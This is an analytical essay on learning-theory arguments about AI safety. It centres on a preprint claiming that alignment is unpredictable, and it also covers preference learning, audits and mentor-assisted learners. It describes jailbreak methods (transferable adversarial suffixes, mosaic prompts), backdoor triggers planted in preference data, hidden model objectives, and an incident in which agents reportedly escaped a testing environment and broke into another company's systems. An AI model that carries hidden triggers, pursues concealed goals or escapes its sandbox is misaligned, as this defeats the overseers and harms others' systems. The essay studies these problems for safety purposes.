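They therefore use the comparisons to learn a set of skills, each reflecting one kind of user. For a new task, the agent learns only which skill to use at each moment. Since every skill should avoid unsafe steps, combinations should too. If each skill scores within δ of the best possible and a run uses at most m skills, the expected number of violations is at most mδ/K.

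In six simulated environments, agents trained only on the task reward had a baseline cost of 1. Two versions of the skill method reduced the average cost to 0.03 and 0.02, while earning 93 and 92 per cent as much reward as an agent that knew the safety rule. Adding the single reward model to the task reward with equal weight gave a cost of 0.05 and 82 per cent of that agent's reward. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, the skill method's average results changed by less than 0.02.

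The theorem about safe and unsafe runs doesn't cover these experiments. In one environment, the compared segments last 64 steps and the personal reward can reach 1 per step, so the theorem requires K to be above 128. Lin and Brown use K = 10 because larger penalties hindered the agents' exploration. A simulated user could therefore prefer a segment with a brief violation to a safe one that serves the user's goal badly. The condition on K is sufficient but not necessary, and the low costs suggest that such cases did little harm.

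The language test was much simpler, with one query and three categories of response, each with safe and harmful versions. The skill method reduced the cost of harmful choices from 0.24 to 0.00, but it also reduced the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

### Where practice departs from the theory

The theorems assume that one reward function produces all the labels. When two users in a crowd choose differently between the same two answers, no reward function fits both choices. A shared safety rule could still be a partial concept, with labels only for pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. But the learner would have to know which pairs those are, and crowd data don't mark them. Li and colleagues also assume that feedback has no errors or contradictions. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, safety got worse as the noise increased, while the task reward hardly changed. Checking only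 task performance would therefore miss the damage.

The true standard may also lie outside the class. Both systems usually score a run by adding up the scores of its steps, but a person may object to a sequence of steps that are each harmless. More comparisons can't correct this error, because no reward function in the class represents the objection. Regret bounds still apply to ordinary labels, but they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best reward function in the class, which may itself be unsafe.

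Finally, nobody knows a useful value of either dimension for the networks in these systems. A small network can represent the score −|y − p| for any ideal level p, so with unlimited precision and a continuous range of answers, Littlestone's dimension is infinite. Rounding the weights makes it finite, but the bound from counting concepts is far too large to help. The cost network that Li and colleagues use for the Goal task has at least 8,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, the bound is more than 250,000 mistakes, over twelve times the number of queries in the experiment.

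## How has the dimension been used to argue that alignment is unpredictable?

Littlestone's dimension may be too hard to compute for such networks. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that this can be true of a language model's safe answers, and that the difficulty partly protects the model. If nobody can estimate how many mistakes the model will make on a request it should refuse, attackers can't plan how to make it behave badly, though honest users also can't be sure that it will behave well.

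The argument doesn't establish that alignment is unpredictable. It relies on hardness results about Littlestone's dimension, which is computed from a table. Under the theorem, attackers can already read that table, and they don't need the dimension.

Spelda and Stritecky posted the paper to the PhilSci Archive as a preprint in July 2025. Špelda's staff page at Charles University, *Mgr. Petr Špelda, Ph.D*, lists his publications and an award from 2026, but no journal version of the paper.

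### Answers as sets of tokens

The preprint starts from a finite class C of answers that a language model could give. The instances are the model's tokens, and each answer is a concept that labels a token 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if it doesn't. This is the explicit setting, where the class is written as a table with a row for each token and a column for each answer.

Some requests are restricted, meaning the model should not fulfil them. The safe concept class, C_safe, contains the acceptable answers to these requests, whether the model learned them in safety training or earlier. For each restricted request r, the concept C\* is the safest answer the model can give.

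For example, suppose a user wants help getting a drug without a prescription and there are four safe answers. If each word is a token, the table looks like this:

| Token | "Sorry, no" | "Sorry, I can't" | "Ask a doctor" | "Ask a pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| can't | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
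| doctor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pharmacist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This class has dimension 2. The token "sorry" splits the answers into two pairs, and "no" or "doctor" then splits whichever pair remains. A class of four concepts can't have a higher dimension.

A table like this leaves out the order of the words. "Add the acid to the water, never the water to the acid" is a standard laboratory rule. Swapping "acid" and "water" throughout gives dangerous advice with the same words, so both answers have the same column. A remark on notation in the preprint can also be read to mean that the label shows whether the i-th token of the model's answer matches the i-th token of the concept. Using pairs of a position and a token as instances would solve the problem, but in the main theorem users get only the table without positions.

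### A learner that labels tokens

The learner in the preprint is an in-context learning algorithm, so it learns from the text in its context without changing the model's weights. At each step it receives the answer so far and a candidate token, and predicts whether the token belongs to the answer. The prediction is a mistake if it differs from C\*'s label for the token. The safety mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes the learner makes on any sequence that fits the safe class. By Littlestone's theorem, no deterministic learner can have a bound below Ldim(C_safe).

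To reach this minimum, Spelda and Stritecky adapt the Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA). Their version starts with all of C_safe on its list and repeats four steps:

1. It generates a candidate token.
2. It splits the list into the answers that contain the token and those that don't.
3. It predicts the label of the part with the larger dimension, or 1 if there is a tie.
4. It keeps the answers that give the token the same label as C\*.

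Suppose the safest answer is "Ask a doctor" and the candidates are "sorry" and then "pharmacist". Both splits are ties, so the algorithm predicts 1 both times and is wrong both times, which leaves only the right answer.

The last step requires someone to supply the correct label after every token. The adversary does this in Littlestone's game, but nobody tells a chatbot in the middle of an answer whether its last token belonged to the safest answer. The bound fails without this feedback. For example, a learner that wrongly settles on "Sorry, no" mislabels all five tokens in "Sorry, no" and "Ask a doctor", whereas SOA with feedback makes at most two mistakes.

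Spelda and Stritecky assume that training has made the model able to generate the safe answer, but the learner still needs labels to pick it out from the other possible answers. A developer could supply these labels during a test, and the bound would then apply to the test rather than to later conversations.

The model also generates the candidate tokens itself, whereas Littlestone's dimension assumes that an adversary chooses the instances. In self-directed learning, the learner chooses the instances and can make far fewer mistakes. With the eight severity rules, it can go through the requests from the mildest upwards and predict "comply" until it is wrong. It makes at most one mistake, although the dimension is 3. An attacker's prompt influences which tokens the model generates, so the real case may lie between these two settings. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's theorem doesn't cover self-directed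 learning, and they left open how hard it is to compute the best mistake bound there.

### Mistakes and danger

The number of mistakes is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a safe answer has 100 positions, each of which can hold either of two interchangeable words, giving 2^100 equally safe answers. If each instance is a pair of a position and a word, the dimension is 100, because the right word at each position is independent of the others. A learner can therefore be wrong about all 100 positions and still produce a safe answer. In another answer, a single mistake, such as leaving out "not", could be dangerous.

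Theorists who study language generation count mistakes in a way that avoids this problem. Their learner must produce new strings from an unknown language, and any new string in the language is correct. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) gives bounds for finite classes based on log2 of the number of languages, and asks whether an analogue of Littlestone's dimension would describe the best bound more closely.

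*No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) proves that for a class of finite Littlestone dimension d, the best generator makes at most on the order of d log(1 + T/d) mistakes in T rounds. A finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee this, since the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T even when the VC dimension is 1. The bound is only an upper limit, so a high Littlestone dimension doesn't imply many mistakes. Generation can be easy even when the dimension is infinite, as it is for the class of languages that contain every even number.

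The preprint also equates the depth of the mistake tree with the length of the answer, although these are different quantities, and this matters for its tests on real models. If "Ask a doctor" were the only safe answer, it would have three tokens, but the class would have dimension 0. A shattered tree of depth 13 requires at least 8,192 answers, even though a single answer can have 13 tokens.

### Proposition 1: mistakes are hard to predict

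Proposition 1 states that it is difficult to predict a model's bad answers, because no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the mistake bound of its safe ones. The proof has four steps:

1. SOA achieves the best possible bound, Ldim(C_safe), but it has to compute or approximate dimensions at every token.
2. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this, according to the hardness results for Littlestone's dimension.
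3. With a large vocabulary and many safeguards, SOA therefore can't find C\* in polynomial time, and nobody can know its mistake bound in advance.
4. So nobody can predict that an answer will be safe before the model generates it and someone inspects it.

The second step relied on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now refuted, but the randomised Satisfiability Hypothesis supports nearly the same bounds. A more serious limitation is that the hardness results apply only to worst-case tables. The table of four answers above isn't hard, and the preprint doesn't show that a real model's safe class is hard.

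Spelda and Stritecky could reply that they claim only that alignment *can* become unpredictable, and that a class assembled from many overlapping safeguards is unlikely to have a neat formula like the one for intervals. But a class can lack any pattern and still have a predictable dimension. If coin flips fill a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, nearly every list of concepts has some row that splits it almost evenly. The adversary can therefore keep halving the list, and the dimension is almost certainly 9, the highest value that 1,000 concepts allow. The dimension is hard to approximate for the tables in the hardness proofs because those tables encode logical formulas or networks.

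The third step concerns only SOA. A language model generates a token in a fraction of a second, so it isn't running SOA on hard tables, and we can infer little about the model from SOA's running time. Other learners, such as the halving algorithm, are fast on a full table. Halving's bound may be far from the best possible one, but it can be computed from the number of columns.

Spelda and Stritecky consider learners that avoid computing the dimension by using a consistency oracle, which returns a concept that fits the labels so far. They set these learners aside because such an oracle is hard to build for non-trivial sequences. In their own setting, though, a program can implement the oracle by searching the columns of the table.

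The fourth step would fail even if the dimension were known. A learner with a bound of two mistakes might make both in its next answer, or neither. Someone who can run the model also doesn't need a mistake bound to forecast its behaviour. If a request leads to an unsafe answer 2 per cent of the time, 1,000 trial runs will usually estimate that rate to within one percentage point. The proposition rules out only predictions made before the model generates its answer. Developers can often accept this limit, because their software can check an answer before showing it to the user.

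### The size of the table

Theorists measure the running times in these results against the size of the table. If the safe answers are few enough to list, halving and column searches are quick. If C_safe contains every safe wording, the number of columns grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The example with two words at each of 100 positions has about 10^30 columns, far too many for any machine to read. Even an algorithm that ran in time proportional to the table's size would take too long here, so the lack of a polynomial-time algorithm makes no practical difference.

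Proposition 1 would be better supported if a short program, rather than a table, described the safe class. The program would compute the label from a token and an answer. Manurangsi and Rubinstein note that in this setting it is NP-hard even to tell whether the dimension is 0. The dimension is 0 only if all the concepts agree on every instance, and looking for a disagreement can amount to solving a satisfiability problem.

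This version needs only the assumption that P differs from NP, which is much more widely accepted than the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its replacement. It also suits language models, which are far smaller than a list of everything they could write. But it is still a worst-case result about one number, so it doesn't fix the third and fourth steps of the proof.

### Safety rules as a puzzle

Spelda and Stritecky extend the argument to attackers by using Manurangsi and Rubinstein's reduction from Label Cover, the problem of assigning values to variables under constraints that each link two variables. They treat the values as the model's tokens and the constraints as safety rules. A safe answer is then built from token assignments that satisfy the constraints, and C_safe is the class that the reduction produces.

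The original reduction doesn't fit this reading. Some of its instances assign values to a whole block of variables, and the others select which constraints to test, so none is a single value. With 100,000 tokens as values and blocks of ten variables, a single block would produce 10^50 rows, whereas the preprint's table has one row per token. The proof that the reduction's tables are hard therefore doesn't apply to a table of tokens and answers.

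The preprint proposes using the reduction to produce safe answers that attackers can't target, and developers could perhaps deliberately build a safe class this way. But the reduction determines what each concept contains, so the concepts would be sets of code words instead of readable refusals. For a satisfiable puzzle, the class would also need at least 2^(20 billion) concepts.

Manurangsi and Rubinstein's counts imply that such a class would also have a predictable dimension, though neither paper says so. Let r be the number of blocks and k the number of copies of each element. The class has at most 2^(2.001rk) concepts, so its dimension is at most 2.001rk. If some assignment meets all the constraints, the dimension is at least 2rk.

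The hard part of the original problem is finding out whether the constraints are consistent. A developer would presumably choose safety rules that are consistent with one another. Anyone who knew the rules were consistent, and knew r and k, would know the dimension to within 0.05 per cent.

### Proposition 2: what attackers can recover

According to Proposition 2, attackers can't force the model to break its safety constraints because they can't reconstruct C_safe, whose concepts show how the constraints combine. The proof is a single sentence stating that the inapproximability of Ldim(C_safe) protects the constraints.

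However, the preprint lets these attackers query the table by asking whether a particular answer in C_safe contains a particular token. With 1,000 safe answers and 100,000 tokens, they can learn the entire table in 100 million queries. They may still be unable to compute the depth of its deepest shattered tree, but this doesn't hide the answers from them.

One could reply that the class may be too large to read in full, or that attackers may learn an answer's words without learning their order. Either could keep some information from attackers, but neither depends on the dimension. For example, if each safe answer is a single secret code word, the dimension is 1, yet an attacker without the table of code words can't guess them.

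Spelda and Stritecky also suggest that a user who knew the approximate value of Ldim(C_safe) would in effect have proof of knowing concepts from the class. But many unrelated classes have the same dimension. The eight severity rules have dimension 3, and so does the class of all labellings of three instances, so a user can't work out any particular rule from the number 3. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that people can learn concepts from a class without approximating its dimension.

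At one point, they treat inapproximability as if it depended on the reader, though in complexity theory it is a property of a family of tables and is the same for every reader. They discuss attackers who plant unsafe answers in the preference data used for training. The dimension of the planted class is supposedly not inapproximable, because its answers reveal some of the constraints, yet its inapproximability supposedly hides the same answers from auditors. The attackers have an advantage only because they know what they planted.

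### Theorem 1: safety symmetry

Theorem 1 combines the two propositions. It concerns a model whose alignment takes the form of a set of safety constraints, where combinations of the constraints determine the safe answers to restricted requests. The user may be honest or malicious, and has two kinds of access:

- The user can interact with the model only through in-context learning, which in practice means writing prompts.
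- The user can query the table of tokens and safe answers, one entry at a time.

According to the theorem, it is hard under these conditions to predict how many mistakes the model will make, relative to the safe answer, when it responds to a restricted request, because Ldim(C_safe) is inapproximable. Spelda and Stritecky call this situation safety symmetry. They expect it to favour honest users if the developers are responsible, because those users get a model that the developers have tested and repaired, while attackers can't break its alignment predictably.

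The theorem does not cover people who can retrain the model. According to the preprint, it also does not cover users who know the safe answer and can give the model a document containing it. But the queries that the theorem allows would let a user work out which tokens each safe answer contains, so it is unclear how much knowledge its conditions exclude.

The symmetry also depends on the honest user and the attacker needing the same number of successes. The user wants every answer to be safe, whereas the attacker may need only one bad answer. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the attacker can't predict which one will work, but 200 attempts give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

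Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, but they say it is still hard to get attacks to converge on answers that precisely contradict the preferred safe ones. Someone who wants dangerous instructions, though, doesn't need to contradict any particular refusal.

Some known attacks fit within the theorem's terms. The preprint mentions adversarial suffixes, strings that a user adds to a forbidden request to make a model comply. A program can search for these strings, and some that work on one model also work on others. An attacker can therefore find a suffix on a model with public weights and use it on a closed one, without estimating any mistake bound. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can make language models broadly misaligned.

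Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, links this vulnerability to in-context learning. The ability to learn from instructions in the prompt makes language models useful, but it also lets attackers redirect them. Millière concludes that alignment is intrinsically difficult to secure without severely reducing what the models can do. If this is right, attackers who can only write prompts still have one of the most effective means of attack.

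### Other impossibility arguments

Spelda and Stritecky distinguish their argument from two others published in 2024. As they describe it, Wolf and colleagues argue that once a language model has acquired harmful capabilities, nobody can remove them. Glukhov and colleagues argue that censoring a model's outputs is an undecidable problem, meaning that no program can judge every output correctly. Their proof uses Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute.

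Both arguments apply directly to attacks. Attackers may find a way to use a harmful capability that remains in the model, and a filter that can't recognise every bad output may let some through. Spelda and Stritecky's argument is about how far an answer departs from a preferred safe one, which needn't affect whether an attack works.

Mosaic prompts, which Glukhov and colleagues describe, show the difference. The attacker splits a forbidden request into several harmless-looking ones and combines the answers. The attack can succeed even when the model makes no mistakes and each answer is acceptable for the question asked.

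Spelda and Stritecky object that undecidability is hard to apply to real models. Their own result has a similar problem, because a particular model with a fixed limit on answer length has one finite table, and inapproximability can't apply to a single table.

### The link to Schurz's justification of induction

The preprint also connects its result to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from past cases to future ones. As David Hume argued, past success can't justify induction without circularity, because expecting that success to continue is itself induction.

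The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes a way round this. In the summary of a talk, UC Irvine's *Optimality Justifications* (2024), he explains that nobody can prove in advance that a method is reliable, but it may be possible to prove it optimal among all the methods accessible to us. *Optimality justifications and the optimality principle* (2022) makes such proofs part of a general theory of how inferences justify beliefs.

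Schurz's main example is meta-induction, which applies induction to the prediction methods themselves. The learner follows the available methods according to their past success. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, notes that the argument relies on the theory of prediction with expert advice, which also provides the regret bounds for noisy labels. With ten methods (N) and 10,000 yes/no predictions (T), the bound √(½ T ln N) limits the learner to about 107 more expected mistakes than the best method makes, or roughly 1 per 100 predictions. The bound holds for any sequence of events, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the future resembles the past.

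Spelda and Stritecky argue that inapproximable mistake bounds strengthen this justification. They write that if agents can't predict one another's mistakes, the only epistemically sound course is to learn optimally from their interactions. Users who don't know how safely a model will respond are in this position. Spelda and Stritecky also sided with Schurz in an earlier article on human and machine learning. According to Charles University's summary of that article, only optimality can justify relying on machine learning, since any attempt to justify its reliability would be circular.

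The hardness results add little to Schurz's argument. The regret bound holds whether or not anyone can compute Littlestone's dimension. If someone found a good way to predict a model's mistakes, a meta-inductive learner could add it to the available methods. Low regret is also not the only reasonable aim when agents can't predict each other. If a known finite class contains the right answer, the halving algorithm limits the total number of mistakes, which is a stronger guarantee than doing nearly as well as the best available method.

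Low regret is also a weak form of safety. If every available method for predicting unsafe answers is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a learner with almost no regret can be wrong nearly as often.

In a related paper, Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that still works when new prediction methods keep joining the pool of strategies. Users of language models would need such a notion too, since researchers keep developing new tests and attackers keep finding new prompts.

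## What do the tests and the proposal to keep safe answers private show?

The tests show that four language models could use a paper supplied with the question to give an answer the testers already knew. The tests don't measure Littlestone's dimension or show that a model's safety is unpredictable. The proposal is to collect preferences in public but train the model on private answers. It depends on keeping those answers secret, and the hardness results don't help with that.

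### One question, four models

Spelda and Stritecky tested their theory with a question about the theory itself. They asked what we can learn from the fact that Littlestone's dimension is hard to compute. They treated this as a restricted request because a bad answer, such as advice to spend more computing power on the problem, would waste resources and might harm the environment. Their preferred answer, taken from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's 2017 paper, was that no efficient learner can commit to a concrete mistake bound.

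Spelda and Stritecky first put the question to a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked for a single sentence beginning with "There", named the 2017 paper as the source, and gave the section that contains the correct answer. The answer was that the hardness reflects inherent barriers to understanding online learnability. They judged this safe, although it leaves out the preferred point.

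They then attached the paper and repeated the question, predicting that the answer would begin with the preferred sentence. The answers from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both did. The method also worked on two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a separate test, a misleading hint led GPT-4o to a wrong answer.

The table gives the length of each answer, counted in steps from one token to the next.

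| Model | Paper attached | Length of preferred answer | Length of model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 13 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 13 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 14 | 47 |

The preferred answer is one step longer for Gemini because the two companies' software splits text into tokens differently.

### Length is not dimension

Spelda and Stritecky treat these lengths as mistake bounds, because they equate an answer's length with the depth of a mistake tree. They conclude that even an optimal learner could make 13 mistakes on the preferred answer, which has a length of 13.

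But a single completion is no evidence of whether the dimension reaches 54. A class with a single answer has dimension 0 however long the answer is, and a shattered tree of depth 54 would need about 1.8 × 10^16 different answers. There may well be that many safe ways to answer a question at length, since a free choice between two words in each of 54 places would be enough.

The predicted bounds were also almost certain to hold. For GPT-4o the prediction was "at least 13", which was guaranteed once the model began its answer by repeating a sentence of length 13. GPT-4o's first answer, written without the paper, had length 54 and would also have met the bound. The bound therefore doesn't distinguish the case that Spelda and Stritecky call unpredictable from the one they call predictable.

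Their own definition counts a mistake as a wrong prediction about whether a token belongs to the preferred answer, and it gives quite different results. If every token the model writes is treated as a prediction that it does belong, GPT-4o with the paper attached made no mistakes in the preferred sentence and up to about 56 in the explanation that followed, which was also correct. A perfect copy of the preferred sentence would score 0 by this definition but 13 by the method in the table.

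### What a test of predictability would need

With the paper attached, a model only had to find and copy the right sentence. This shows that a document in the prompt can influence an answer, which hardly anyone would dispute and which doesn't depend on mistake trees.

The test without the paper is even weaker evidence of unpredictability, because Spelda and Stritecky made no forecast for it that could have failed. A single answer also doesn't show how often a prompt leads to a safe one. A proper test would run each prompt many times and ask people beforehand to predict the share of safe answers.

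Four successes with four models don't establish that the method is reliable either. A method that worked only 47 per cent of the time would succeed in all four independent trials about one time in twenty. Spelda and Stritecky call their empirical support "indicative" and warn that the method may fail on other models or on other occasions.

The question was also harmless, so no model had to refuse anything and the tests hardly involved safety training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a broader kind of test. The test suite is designed to cover as many statements as possible in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, with a small number of representative examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones. Users can learn roughly what to expect from such compliance rates, though they can't use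 them to predict any single answer.

### Corrupted preference data

Safety symmetry, in which honest users and attackers find a model equally hard to predict, no longer holds if attackers help to train the model. Spelda and Stritecky take their example from a 2024 paper by Rando and Tramèr. In it, some of the people who compare answers for the developer prefer harmful ones whenever a request contains a certain trigger word. The trained model behaves well in ordinary tests, but anyone who knows the trigger can use it to get harmful answers.

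Spelda and Stritecky argue that unpredictability then becomes a problem for auditors. In their view, auditors who can only write prompts can't easily elicit the planted answers, because the Littlestone dimension of the planted class is hard to approximate. They suggest that this could also explain why some planted behaviour survives later safety training.

A simpler explanation for the auditors' difficulty is that there are too many possible triggers to test. Suppose the trigger is one of 100,000 words and each test prompt contains one candidate. The possible triggers then form a class of Littlestone dimension 1, since each concept assigns the label 1 to only one instance, yet an auditor may need 100,000 tests to find the trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of three words, that number would rise to 10^15. Safety training that never includes the trigger may do little to change behaviour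 that only the trigger sets off, which could explain why the behaviour persists.

An auditor who can read the preference data has a better chance of noticing a word that keeps appearing where people chose the harmful answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which one team had a model's weights and training data, while another could only send the model prompts and read its outputs. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective. Keeping preference data secret can therefore protect the people who corrupted it.

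### Public preferences and private answers

Spelda and Stritecky also want the values behind a model to have democratic legitimacy, so they say developers should collect preferences in a transparent, accountable and participatory way. They see a conflict with safety, because if people choose safe answers to restricted requests in public, attackers can read the answers that the symmetry was supposed to hide.

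Their solution is to separate the preferences from the training answers. The developer collects and combines preferences in public, then trains the model on a different set of answers, which it generates from those preferences and keeps private. For example, the public might agree that a chatbot should send people to a doctor rather than help them get drugs without a prescription. The developer would then generate thousands of answers that follow this preference and keep them private.

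Anthropic already does something similar with its Claude models. In January 2026 it published the full text of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. However, Anthropic wrote the constitution itself, with feedback from outside experts. It says it published the text for transparency, so that readers can tell which behaviour it intends.

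The public can also contribute principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers used the online deliberation platform Polis to turn public preferences into a constitution and then trained a model to follow it. Publishing such principles doesn't reveal the training answers, so the conflict that worries Spelda and Stritecky arises mainly when people choose between concrete answers.

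OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of that kind. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. On average they agreed about 80 per cent of the time with a model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the survey suggested and published the data. Attackers can therefore see which answers people preferred, but this probably helps them little, because the prompts focused on questions where the ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion.

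### Hardness or ordinary secrecy?

The proposal's protection comes from keeping the answers secret, not from the difficulty of computing Littlestone's dimension. Even a fast algorithm for the dimension would need the table of answers as its input, so an attacker without the private answers couldn't use it. If the answers leaked, the attacker could read them directly, however hard the dimension is to compute.

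Spelda and Stritecky even weaken that secrecy, because their proposal still allows the token queries that would eventually reveal the whole table.

Encryption uses computational hardness to protect secrets, since an eavesdropper who knows a public key may still be unable to compute the private key in any reasonable time. A comparable theorem for private answers would have to show that nobody can efficiently work them out from the public preferences and the model's outputs. It would also have to hold for typical cases, because a cipher that is hard to break only in rare cases is useless. The hardness results for Littlestone's dimension meet neither condition.

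It is hard to see how such a theorem could hold for the content of the answers, as opposed to their exact wording. The private answers have to follow the public preferences, or the process loses its democratic basis, so anyone who reads the preferences can guess roughly what the answers contain. The model also has to give similar answers to users who make restricted requests, so attackers can see such answers by making those requests themselves.

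Training material can also leak. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that models with public weights repeat a significant amount of the data developers used to shape their behaviour, although the method doesn't immediately work on closed models. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an internal document about its values before Anthropic officially released the constitution.

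There is still a reasonable argument for keeping particular tests or filters confidential, and it doesn't rely on a hardness theorem. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, warns that very detailed transparency about behavioural training could show bad actors how to subvert it.

### What the public could no longer check

Keeping the answers private makes it harder to tell whether they follow the preferences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that people disagree about how strict a model's guardrails should be, and that even people who seem to share a value such as truthfulness define it in conflicting ways. In the prescription example, one developer might generate curt refusals and another might add detailed advice about the drug's risks, and both could say they were following the same public preference. People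 could compare the results by using the models, but they would see only the answers to questions they thought to ask.

Turning preferences into rules is uncertain even when much of the process is public. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with the survey's participants, so it may have misread what they meant. Private answers would add another step that participants couldn't check.

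Spelda and Stritecky's call for public preferences is sound even without the private answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that preference data typically come from paid annotators, whose disagreements developers resolve only implicitly. It also points out that the method of *Collective Constitutional AI* has no formal guarantees, and recommends tools from voting theory. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

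Developers can also publish selected answers without publishing everything. The Model Spec includes short examples of good and bad answers to difficult prompts, which help readers see the limits. It leaves out the details of training, and OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation". The examples give the public something specific to criticise, while attackers learn little about how OpenAI produces the behaviour.

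McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, report that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents of this kind that they also use in training. They think a US law requiring companies to disclose such documents would probably be constitutional, but a law dictating the values in them would often conflict with the right to free speech.

### Audits behind closed doors

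Outside auditors could check private answers without publishing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent reviewers verify companies' safety claims using deep but secure access to non-public information. For Spelda and Stritecky's proposal, an auditor could do part of this simply by drawing 300 private answers at random and comparing them with the public preferences. If none violated the preferences, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the whole set did.

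This would verify the training answers but not the trained model, which may behave differently. Goyal and colleagues measured how much different resources help with three kinds of audit:

- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from access to the model's internals.
- To find out whether a developer had swapped the model's real outputs for others, access to the internals was decisive.
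- To detect lies by language models, most of the benefit of access came from the last of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

Companies don't always give auditors the access they need. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

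Control over publication is also disputed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. If companies kept their safe answers private on similar terms, they could also influence whether people learned that those answers had departed from the public's preferences.

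## Can a learner avoid irreparable mistakes by asking for help?

A learner can avoid irreparable mistakes almost as well as a trusted mentor if it asks for help whenever an input is unlike those it has asked about before. Theorists have proved this for mentors whose policy belongs to a class of finite Littlestone dimension, assuming that copying what the mentor did in a very similar situation is never very dangerous. A mistake bound alone doesn't prevent irreparable mistakes, because a chatbot with a bound of three may still comply with three requests it should have refused, and one of those could cause a disaster.

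### Pivotal decisions

Jessica Taylor's forum post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* considers online learning as a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that a concept learned from examples may fail in new environments, partly because the training data may not cover every case that matters. Guarantees for random samples don't help in a new environment, but online learning guarantees hold for any sequence of cases.

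However, online learning assumes that the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. For a deployed AI system, someone would have to judge every decision correctly. Even then, as Taylor points out, nobody knows when the errors will occur, and one may fall on a pivotal decision.

Taylor's alternative is active learning, in which the learner looks for a case that divides the remaining hypotheses and asks a person about it. If every question halves the list, 20 questions are enough for a million hypotheses. But some sets don't split evenly. Suppose the hypotheses are one base rule and a million variants, each differing from it on a different case. If the base rule is correct, each question eliminates only one variant. This class, like the class of hidden trigger words in corrupted preference data, has Littlestone dimension 1, but finding the right rule could take a million questions.

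### Multiplying the chances

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) add the possibility of catastrophe to the game. In each of T rounds, the learner receives an input and either takes an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

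Small risks add up under this rule. A learner with a 99.99 per cent chance of staying safe in each round has a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 10,000 rounds.

Regret here is the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach 0 as T grows, whereas ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per round to approach 0. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach 0. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

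To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the learner needs some notion of similarity. Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, such as n measurements of a patient. If π is the mentor's policy and μ the payoff, Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

They call this local generalization. It limits the harm of treating one patient as the mentor would treat a similar one.

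### Why a mentor and similarity aren't enough

If the mentor's policy can be anything, a learner that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into f equal sections and choose the safe action in each section by a coin flip. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner predict it in the next.

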